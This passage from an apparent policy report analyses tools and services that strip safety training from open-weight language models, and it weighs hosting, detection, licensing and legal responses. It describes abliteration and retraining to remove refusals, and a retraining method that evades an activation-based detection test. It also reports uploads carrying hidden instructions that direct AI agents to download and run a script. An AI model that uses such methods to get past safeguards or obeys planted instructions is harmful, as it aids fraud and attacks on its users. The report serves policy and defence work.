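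Withdrawing the derivatives did not affect Heretic itself, which stayed available because it contains no Llama weights and works on other developers' models. The project also had no control over stripped Llama models that other people had uploaded. Even if Meta pursued all of these, most stripped models would remain. The figures from 10a Labs imply that Llama accounts for roughly 30 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face, about the same share as Alibaba's Qwen family.

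The Heretic Project also made its code harder to remove. It set up a copy on a German site and put its official releases on a network of volunteers' computers, where no single company can delete them. Each release is 200 to 300 kilobytes, smaller than many photographs. In a plan posted for its users, the project admitted that its models were more exposed to removal than its code, because nearly all of them were on Hugging Face.

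Another weakness, according to the same plan, was that only Weidmann could change the official code. He died in November. Existing releases should keep working on the models they already support, but someone else will have to adapt the program to new model designs.

### Permissive licences

Many developers could not send a notice like Meta's because they release their models under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute a model as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. The Apache 2.0 licence adds patent terms and a few conditions, such as marking changed files. Neither restricts what people may change or why, so someone who removes a model's refusals and meets these conditions has complied with the licence. The developer could still object to the modified model's name if it implied an endorsement.

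OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, Alibaba did the same with its Qwen3 models, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. These developers could choose stricter terms for future models, but people who already have the old ones can keep using them under the old terms.

A developer that switched to a licence forbidding removal would hurt its reputation with the many programmers who hold that "open source should mean unrestricted use". A participant put it that way in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, a discussion on the forum of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of the term. The developer would also have to stop calling its model open source, and may lose users to a rival that allows removal. Licences are therefore a weak basis for a general restriction, because the developers who most want their models to spread have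 the least reason to write strict ones.

### Hugging Face's policy and how it has used it

A hosting site can delete a file even if the model's licence allows the modification. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face's content policy, dated April 2025, makes content designed for hacking or for generating malicious code "subject to immediate action". The company can disable files or close accounts. It has also reserved the power to moderate models outside its listed categories, and ConductAtlas notes that the clause sets no criteria for this. Hugging Face could therefore remove all models stripped of their safety training under its existing rules.

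Another term may fit stripped models better than the terms on hacking do. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas lists this as a duty on Australian users. The duty depends on what others could do with the upload, so a producer could not defend a model by saying it was designed for research. Someone who has deliberately removed a model's refusals would struggle to show that they had minimised the risk.

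In practice Hugging Face has acted against very few stripped models. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". The model it took down in October, whose name advertised offensive cyber operations, was a version of GLM-5.3. On 11 November the same uploader still offered another version, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A version from a different uploader was described as built for offensive security, and its makers claimed that it had written working ransomware and keyloggers, programs that record what a victim types. That claim falls under the ban on generating malicious code at least as clearly as the deleted model's name did.

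Hugging Face has also enforced its rules on sexual material unevenly. Its policy forbids sexual content made without the subject's consent, yet Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on the site with explicit file names, made to produce pornographic images of female celebrities.

Hugging Face has been firmer with uploads that could harm the people who download them. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm Malspark found five uploads with harmful files in November. Two contained a Windows trojan, and three carried hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. At least four of the five had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, so the attackers were evidently targeting people looking for models with their safety training removed. Hugging Face had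 disabled all five by 29 November, but one of the files was still available from Ollama, where it had been downloaded 173 times.

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for 12.93 billion dollars. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and said it hosted more than 3 million models. The 6,500 tagged models are about 0.2 percent of that total, and a keyword search would find them, so expense does not explain why Hugging Face has not deleted them.

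The purchase could loosen or tighten the policy. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models, so it has a reason to keep the catalogue large. But it is also more exposed to political pressure than a start-up, as its commitments to the White House suggest.

### Three accounts and half the copies

Redistributors look like a better target for a hosting rule than producers, because fewer accounts are responsible for a large share of the output. In 10a Labs' count, three accounts made 4,205 of the 8,164 repackaged copies, or 52 percent (2,905, 936 and 364 each). The 22 most active producers made only 31 percent of the originals.

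If Hugging Face closed all three accounts, 3,959 repackaged copies and all 3,471 originals would remain. How many models would become harder to run depends on how the deleted copies were distributed. If they were spread at random, a model with two copies would have about a one in four chance of losing both, while a model with nine would have about a one in 400 chance of losing them all. One popular producer's originals had more than nine copies each on average, so nearly all the models that people most want would keep at least one copy, and those that lost every copy would mostly be obscure.

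Other people could also redo the repackaging, which needs little judgement and much of which is already automated. Users who send requests to the largest account could send them to any of the roughly 1,000 other redistributors instead. The effect would probably be greatest for new models, since somebody would have to notice and convert each one. That might add days or weeks, but the delay would shrink as others took over.

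Closing whole accounts would also remove a lot of ordinary material. The third account belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models, and closing it would delete about 70 other files for every stripped one. Deleting only the stripped copies would avoid this, but Hugging Face would have to identify them first.

The second-largest account disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, and the firm does not report who removed it or why. It says that copies of the account's 936 files persist elsewhere, but not how many. It did not measure whether fewer people used those models afterwards. Download counts from before and after the disappearance could help show whether use fell.

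Ollama may have more influence over applications than any of the three accounts, because its catalogue offers the most widely used family of stripped models by default. Removing that listing would inconvenience many developers, though they could switch to a file hosted elsewhere. It would hardly affect companies with their own servers. Venice.ai, for example, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a stripped model from the creator of that family and already has its own copy.

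### The move from Civitai to Hugging Face

The best evidence on whether models banned from one hosting site move to others comes from image models. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban models made to depict real people. Many users had used these models to make pornography of people without their consent. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that the site deleted at least 50,000 of them.

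Hundreds of people joined a chat channel to find and repost deleted models, some using software that uploaded them in batches, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. More than 5,000 of these models ended up on Hugging Face under names like "Test model". The group built a separate website where people could look up a model's old name and find the new copy.

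Those 5,000 models are at most a tenth of what Civitai deleted. The rest may have gone to other sites or private collections, and the archivists probably saved the most popular models first, so well over a tenth of the use could have survived. Still, someone who knew only a celebrity's name could no longer find the model by searching Hugging Face. Like Britain's blocking of piracy sites, the ban seems to have left the material available to determined people but made it less convenient for everyone else to get.

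Civitai also gave uploaders a short period before the deletions, which was fair to them but left time to copy everything. A host could limit copying by deleting first and hearing appeals afterwards, but this would be harder on researchers whose uploads it removed by mistake.

Producers of stripped language models now label them openly because they have no reason not to. Under a ban, they could also disguise them with names like "Test model", and a host would need some way of recognising a stripped model without its label.

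### Detecting altered safety training

A host can easily recognise an exact copy of a banned file by calculating its digital fingerprint, as Cornelißen did with the file on Ollama. Compressing the model or converting it to another format changes the fingerprint, so this check misses repackaged copies. Comparing the weights with the developer's original would show that they had been changed, but harmless adaptations change the weights too. The host could also test the model with harmful questions, but this is slow, and a producer could train the model to refuse the questions commonly used in tests and answer the rest.

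Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tried looking inside the model instead. The method gives a model pairs of similar requests, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse, and records its internal activity. In a model with intact safety training, the harmful and harmless requests should produce clearly different patterns. The test finds the direction that best separates the two groups and measures how far apart they are along it:

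separation = (average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests) ÷ typical spread within a group

A model passes if the separation is above 3.5. The test takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre chip. Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, ran it on 14 models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that it detects some kinds of alteration but not others.

| Model | Separation | Result |
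|---|---|---|
| Raw models and some retrained to comply | 0.5 to 1.4 | Fails clearly |
| Abliterated Llama 3.1 | 3.33 | Fails narrowly |
| Abliterated Gemma 2 | 4.54 | Passes, unless compared with the original |
| Another model retrained to comply | 5.45 | Passes, even when compared with the original |

The last model complied with 97 percent of harmful requests although its internal patterns looked normal. If a host relied on this test, producers could switch to that kind of retraining. Messenger reports that a comparison with the original catches the abliterated Gemma model, but that model's refusal direction had a similarity of 0.84 to the original's, above the paper's passing minimum of 0.8. To catch it, the comparison would need a stricter limit or would have to rely on a change in the separation.

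The test classified 10 of the 14 models correctly when Messenger set the thresholds without using the model being tested. Half of the 14 were ordinary models trained to follow instructions, so random guessing would be right about half the time and would get ten or more right in about 9 percent of attempts. The individual measurements were also imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals typically 3.4 wide, more than twice the distance between a clear fail and a pass.

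Relying on the test would also be unfair to some uploaders. An ordinary model from the French company Mistral scored 1.39 and complied with 95 percent of harmful requests, although nobody had stripped it. The score correctly reflected weak safety training, but a host that treated it as proof of tampering would have wrongly accused the uploader. If a million of Hugging Face's models are language models, a test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the intact ones would flag about 10,000, more than all the openly labelled stripped models on the site in July.

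A host could use this kind of detection to decide which uploads a person should look at first, but it isn't accurate enough to be the basis for deleting models automatically.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can also make removing safety training matter less by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which works best on broad fields of knowledge. It works less well on narrow scientific topics, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

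Filtering can take little computing power. One filter used less than 1 percent of what was needed to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents. A larger problem is that a model may infer dangerous facts from harmless ones, and nobody yet knows how often this happens in the most capable models. Casper and colleagues also cite a study in which filtering proved ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the filter may have done little to keep the retrained versions below OpenAI's danger thresholds.

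Hacking is hard to filter out of training data because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, which doubled the share of tasks it failed. Its predecessor scored 33 percent. By 11 November an uploader on Hugging Face was advertising an "unrestricted" version of the filtered model, which is a somewhat weaker hacking tool than it would have been without the filtering but a much stronger one than Moonshot's previous model.

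### Making refusals harder to remove

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's refusals harder to remove. In one approach, the developer simulates an attack during training by repeatedly retraining a copy of the model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, then adjusts the original so that the same attack is less effective. Developers can also train a model to explain its refusals at length, with a similar aim.

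Such defences have often failed when people other than their inventors attacked them. Casper and colleagues conclude that with enough data and retraining, anyone can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can at most hope to make this burdensome. If a defence raised the cost of stripping GLM-5.3 to roughly 12,000 dollars, ten times what Anthropic found, most hobbyists could not afford it, but a single person who paid could publish the result for everyone. Tamper resistance is therefore worth more when hosts also remove stripped copies, because more people then have to strip the model themselves.

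### Testing a stripped version before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can test a copy with the safety training removed, as OpenAI did with a retrained version of gpt-oss. This shows the developer what the model can do without that training, though it doesn't make the training any harder to remove.

The test has to come before release because a developer cannot recall weights once they are published. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its closed models, after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw the larger gpt-oss model in the same way, because people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues also suggest releasing a model in stages, for example by offering it first as a hosted service and publishing the weights only after watching how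 people use it.

A test is useful only if a bad result can change the developer's plans. A company will be tempted to find the result acceptable if it has announced a release date and its competitors are publishing similar models. Outside testers would have less reason to do so, provided they could themselves examine the copy of the model with its safety training removed.

No reliable count exists of the developers who take any of these measures. OpenAI and Moonshot are known to have filtered data, and OpenAI is also known to have tested a modified version of its model. Casper and colleagues report that developers commonly block websites known for toxic or adult content, but have no standard way of doing so and often don't disclose how much data they filtered. An outsider usually can't tell whether a developer skipped these measures or took them without saying so.

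## Comparing the possible rules

Five earlier attempts to restrict tools give some idea of what a rule on removal tools could achieve. The scores in the table are judgements, because in most cases nobody measured the effect directly.

| Restriction | Harm reduced | Research chilled | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright ban on lock-breaking tools | Unmeasured, probably little | Moderate | Poor on the tool ban, good on action against piracy sites |
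| Export controls on encryption | Unmeasured, though strong encryption probably spread more slowly for several years | High for some cryptographers | Poor |
| Criminal offences for hacking tools | Unmeasured | Moderate, at least until courts and prosecutors narrowed the laws | Poor on crime, fair on research |
| Export controls on intrusion software | Little visible | Moderate until the 2017 exemptions | Poor on the spyware trade, fair on research |
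| Action against services and pirated copies | Some, but short-lived or partly offset | None recorded | Good |

Action against services looks best partly because researchers can count attacks and servers but not the crimes that a hacking-tool law prevented. But it also had a real advantage, because it interrupted services that customers needed to keep using. Offenders still adapted. Fortra, which owns the hacking tool Cobalt Strike, told ITPro it had expected criminals to change their methods, "and that has proven to be true".

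### How far the comparisons hold

| Tool | Easy to copy | Foreign supply | Disclosure leads to a repair | Skill it replaces | Supplier can see users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-breaking programs | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, if the lock changes | Much | No |
| Encryption software | Yes | Yes | Not relevant | Much | No |
| Exploits and free hacking tools | Yes | Yes | Usually, for exploits | Some to much | No |
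| Commercial spyware | Less easily | Yes | Sometimes | Much | Yes |
| Booters (websites that rent out attacks) | No | Yes | No | Nearly all | Yes |
| Pirated Cobalt Strike | Yes | Yes | Partly, in new versions | Much | No |
| Removal tools | Yes | Yes | Not for released weights | Much, but only for stripping | No |

Removal tools differ from software exploits most clearly in whether the flaw can be fixed. Vendors can patch software after someone publishes an exploit, but developers can't patch weights that people have already downloaded. They can make future models harder to strip, so the argument that disclosure gets flaws fixed applies only to those models.

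A delay is also less useful, because holding back a stripped model doesn't give anyone time to repair the original. The delay helps only if defenders use it to protect whatever the model might be used to attack. They can do this for software, but protecting people from fraud is much harder.

Booters did almost all the technical work for their customers, so a customer who lost one couldn't attack anybody without finding a replacement. Heretic replaces only the skill of removing refusals, and an offender can skip that step by downloading a model that has already had them removed. Losing Heretic would probably stop fewer people than losing a booter did.

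Foreign supply is a problem because both the tools and the original models can come from abroad. 10a Labs found that 1 percent of new stripped models in early 2024 were based on Chinese-built models. Since the second quarter of 2025, that quarterly share has ranged from 43 to 55 percent. A country can extend its law to its own citizens overseas, as Britain does for makers of fake-nude generators in *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026), but that would not have covered a German programmer publishing from Germany.

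Removal tools are most like lock-breaking programs and encryption software in how they spread, and governments struggled to contain both. Hosted services are more like booters because they take payments and receive every request, even if they choose not to log it.

### Punishing harmful use only

Legislators could leave tools and models unrestricted and punish only the people who use them to commit crimes. This option depends on the third premise, that a rule would reduce harmful use, because only the fear of prosecution would deter people. The closest precedent is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the American law against publishing intimate images without consent.

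Early evidence on that act is discouraging. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied three websites after two events in spring 2025. The House of Representatives passed the act in late April, and about a week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for fake pornography of real people, shut down. The researchers used trends in other kinds of pornography on each site to estimate how much fake material people would have posted without these events. Actual activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three sites.

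Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro can't separate the law's effect from the closure's, and on one site the growth began before either. They also found no evidence that the sites were taking material down. Their results therefore show how people responded to the announcement of a law, and vigorous enforcement might have had a larger effect.

Critics can object that punishment comes too late for the victims, which matters most for an attack that could kill thousands. Defenders of this option can reply that such laws place almost no burden on researchers and mostly exist already. That is a good reason to enforce them whatever else a government does, but it doesn't answer the objection about mass-casualty attacks, because the threat of prison will not deter someone prepared to die in one.

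### Liability for supplying a tool with criminal intent

A second option is to punish people who supply a removal tool, or a model stripped of its safety training, in order to help criminals. The Budapest Convention's article on hacking tools is the obvious template. This rule also depends on the third premise, because it would reduce harm only if offenders rely on suppliers whose criminal intent a prosecutor could prove. There is little sign that they do, since an offender can instead download a stripped model that has been published openly.

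The rule would therefore exclude nearly everyone who supplies these models, including Heretic's developers. Its supporters can argue that it should, because it would still cover someone who builds a scam chatbot for a gang without making ordinary research illegal.

Researchers might still fear a law that does not apply to their work. In 2007, German programmers withdrew exploits because of a law. The country's constitutional court later explained that it did not apply to most such work. Legislators could prevent some of this fear by stating in the original statute which work it does not cover.

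### Duties on hosted services

A rule could require companies that sell access to stripped models to check who their customers are, keep records and block requests connected with the most serious crimes. It would be fairly easy to enforce. The second premise, that a larger supply causes more harm, is less certain. If customers could do as much damage with an intact model, supervising the stripped one would achieve little. The premise is most plausible for the largest models, which few people can run at home.

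These duties would also cover some models made with free tools. 10a Labs found that Venice.ai sells access to a model whose safety training was removed with Heretic, a free tool.

Booter seizures are the closest precedent, although they closed illegal sites and this rule would regulate legal ones. Vu and colleagues describe how British police also set up fake booters, which let customers register and then showed them a warning. Discussions on underground forums suggested that the whole campaign made customers feel less safe and led some operators to quit. Compulsory records could have a similar effect on offenders, because they would know that a company could identify them.

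Customers might move to a foreign service or rent a server and run the model themselves. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor whom Wright quotes, already expects a "grey market" in models without safeguards. Attacks recovered quickly after the booter seizures, which supports this objection. But running a very large model on a rented server takes more skill and money than finding another booter, so customers may move more slowly in this case.

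Security firms would also object that the records could expose their clients' weaknesses. A law could let verified firms keep the records themselves and produce them only under a court order.

### Duties on hosting platforms

A rule could require sites such as Hugging Face to remove stripped models when someone reports them, or to make users log in and accept conditions before downloading them. This rule depends heavily on the third premise, because it achieves nothing if people can easily find the same files elsewhere.

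The closest precedent is Civitai's ban on image models of real people. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a wider study of how such models spread, found 23,947 image models on eight sites, advertised for uses that the sites' own policies prohibit or restrict. About three-quarters were for sexual or nude images. The sites had mirrored about 41 percent of the models from one another. One archive, which publishes no content policy, kept about 12 percent of the models available after their original sites had banned them. It received a sudden influx of models from Civitai on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules.

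The 12 percent is a share of all the models in the study, not of the banned ones, so it doesn't show how often bans fail. The researchers couldn't count models that had disappeared from every site.

These findings are a serious objection to a rule that covers one site, but a weaker objection to a rule that covers all the large sites. According to Wang and colleagues, the archive links to files that other platforms store. If those platforms all had to remove a file, the archive's link would stop working. Someone could still store the file in a country without the rule, but it would be harder to find.

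Search engines could make that even harder. Vu and colleagues report that Britain's National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 requests to remove booters from its results between April and August 2024, and that booters have since almost disappeared from search engines.

Hosts would also have to check accounts other than the producers'. Only 24 percent of the producers 10a Labs identified also repackage models, so deleting an original usually leaves copies on other people's accounts. Under pressure to remove so many files, a cautious host may also delete lawful research. GitHub removed youtube-dl in this way, so the rule would need a quick appeals process.

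### A general ban on removal tools

The broadest option would ban making or supplying any program that removes refusals, regardless of the maker's or supplier's purpose. The argument for it depends on all four premises, and the third looks weakest. The closest precedent is copyright law's ban on tools for breaking digital locks, which has not stopped people from decrypting DVDs. Heretic would be at least as hard to suppress as those tools, because volunteers already keep copies of it on their own computers.

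Britain offers a newer example of a broad ban. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill (Eleventh sitting) Debate* (2025) records a minister presenting an offence covering any electronic device that could be used in vehicle theft, so that it will apply to devices nobody has invented yet. Defendants can escape conviction by showing they had no criminal intent. London's police estimated that thieves use electronic devices in about 60 percent of the city's vehicle thefts. No one has a comparable figure for models stripped of safety training, and police can't confiscate every copy of a program as they can a device.

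A ban would also cover software that researchers use to measure danger. The research group FAR.AI offers *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, which removes a model's safeguards by retraining it or suppressing refusal, then tests the model's knowledge, refusal rate on dangerous requests and writing quality. A criminal could use the toolkit to remove safeguards, even though it was built to measure how much they matter.

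Supporters of a ban could propose an exemption for research. The toolkit is public, so anyone can use it, not just other researchers. An exemption that allowed publication would therefore undo much of the ban, while one that forbade it would stop researchers from sharing their tools, which is also a gap in the American copyright exemptions.

### Duties on developers before release

A government could instead require developers to remove the safety training from a copy of each advanced model, test that copy, and withhold the model's weights if the copy is too dangerous. The case for this rule starts from the assumption that somebody will remove the refusals anyway, so it doesn't depend on any claim about removal tools. It depends most on the second premise, since withholding a model prevents harm only if people would have done more damage with it than with the models already available.

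The closest rule in force is the European Union's requirement that developers assess and reduce systemic risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the ease of removing safeguards has raised the question of whether some open-weight models should face special requirements. In the United States, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a September draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

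Opponents fear that such rules would end open release in practice. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while wanting to prohibit "everything that makes them good". Masnick adds that OpenAI and Google signed Nvidia's open letter defending open weights a few days after it appeared, leaving Anthropic as the only major developer that had not signed.

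This objection applies much more to the power to block a release than to testing. Stripping a copy costs very little for a company that can train an advanced model, although thorough testing would cost more. Legislators could allow regulators to block only models that exceed a published danger threshold once stripped.

Foreign supply is a harder problem because an American rule could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights. The rule would work much better if China adopted a similar one.

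### A break-even calculation

Whether a ban on removal tools is worth having depends on numbers that nobody has measured, but invented ones can show which matter most. Suppose that crimes involving stripped models cause 100 million dollars of harm a year (*H*), and that a ban would cost lawful users 4 million dollars a year (*C*). Let *s* be the share of the harm that would not happen without a removal tool. Let *d* be the share of the users responsible for that harm whom the ban would deter, meaning that they give up instead of finding another supplier. If these users each cause about the same amount of harm, the ban is worth having only if:

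*H* × *s* × *d* > *C*

If 20 percent of the harm requires a removal tool and the ban deters 20 percent of the people who would use one, the ban prevents 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 million dollars of harm and breaks even. The table shows the net benefit in millions of dollars for other percentages.

| Share of harm that needs a removal tool | 5% of users deterred | 20% deterred | 50% deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
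| 5% | −3.75 | −3 | −1.5 |
| 20% | −3 | 0 | +6 |
| 50% | −1.5 | +6 | +21 |

To break even, the ban has to deter 80 percent of the offenders who need a removal tool if only 5 percent of the harm depends on one, but only 8 percent if half the harm does. The real values are probably towards the top left of the table, because offenders can use jailbreaks or models whose safety training somebody has already removed, which lowers *s*, and removal tools are easy to copy, which lowers *d*.

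A small chance of catastrophe could change the result. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone uses a stripped model in an attack that costs a trillion dollars. This adds 100 million dollars to the expected yearly harm, so *s* × *d* has to exceed only 2 percent instead of 4 percent. But a person planning such an attack is probably much harder to deter than a casual fraudster, so applying the same *d* to both would exaggerate the benefit of the ban.

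A cheaper rule can be worthwhile by the same calculation. If duties on hosted services cost lawful users only 1 million dollars and deterred 20 percent of the relevant offenders, they would break even if 5 percent of the original 100 million dollars of harm depended on a hosted service.

### What a narrow offence would need

An offence could avoid most of the costs of a general ban if it covered only suppliers who mean to help with serious crime or know that they are doing so. A draft might have four parts:

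1. It is an offence to supply a removal tool, a stripped model or access to one, intending that someone use it to commit a listed serious crime or knowing that the recipient plans to commit one.
2. A supplier's general awareness that some users may commit crimes is not enough. Prosecutors must prove intent from outward evidence, such as the design, the advertising or messages to customers.
3. Making, sharing or publishing a tool or model for good-faith research, security testing or teaching is not an offence. Once a defendant offers evidence of such a purpose, prosecutors must disprove it.
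4. The law expires after three years unless the legislature renews it following a published review.

The list of crimes could include computer intrusion, fraud, child sexual abuse and attacks with weapons of mass destruction. It would leave out political speech, so a person would not break the rule by removing a model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square.

Britain's offence for fake-nude generators uses a reasonable-person test, which works well enough for a program with one obvious use. But removing refusals has many uses, and reasonable people disagree about which is the main one, so the draft requires actual intent or knowledge instead.

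The draft also leaves out possession. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026), Britain's offence for generators of child abuse images, covers possession, so it needs a defence for people who received a generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

The research defence covers tools as well as experiments, and nobody has to apply for it. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* describes a stricter planned defence for AI testers, whom ministers must authorise under regulations that Parliament has approved in draft. Advance approval suits tests that produce illegal images, but requiring it for work on refusals would exclude many students and independent researchers. If no approval is required, however, criminals will claim to be researchers, and courts will have to judge whether those claims are honest.

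The review date matters because open-weight models are improving quickly and the evidence of misuse is thin. In the copyright review held every three years, researchers must prove they need an exemption, whereas the draft would require the government to justify keeping the offence. The government would need to publish the number of prosecutions, what police found on seized computers, and examples of abandoned research.

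Three cases show whom the draft would cover.

Publishing a one-command tool like Heretic for anyone to download would be legal, even if its author knew criminals discussed it on forums. The author would commit an offence by helping a forum member who had said they wanted the tool for scam calls. Somebody who released a modified version and advertised it for stealing passwords could also be guilty, because the advertising would be evidence of intent.

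The offence would not cover an academic paper explaining how to remove refusals, because the paper is not a tool, a model or access to one. Code published with the paper could count as a tool, but the researchers who published it would lack the necessary intent and could also rely on the research defence. The same reasoning applies to FAR.AI's toolkit. A researcher who privately sent the code to someone they knew was planning a fraud would be guilty, even if they held a university post.

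**A paid service.** The company Abliteration would probably not be guilty as long as it stuck to its advertised purposes. It offers its models to security testers, safety teams, researchers and defence contractors on its sales page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*. Journalists obtained password-stealing code from the service, which shows that the model can produce such code but not that the company intends it to. The company could be guilty if its staff helped a customer who had told them about a planned theft. A clause like the one in *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* would also make its directors liable if they had consented.

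By default, however, the company keeps no record of customers' requests, so prosecutors would struggle to prove what it knew. The offence would also give services a reason to learn as little as possible about their customers. A legislature that wanted to regulate paid services would therefore have to require records separately.
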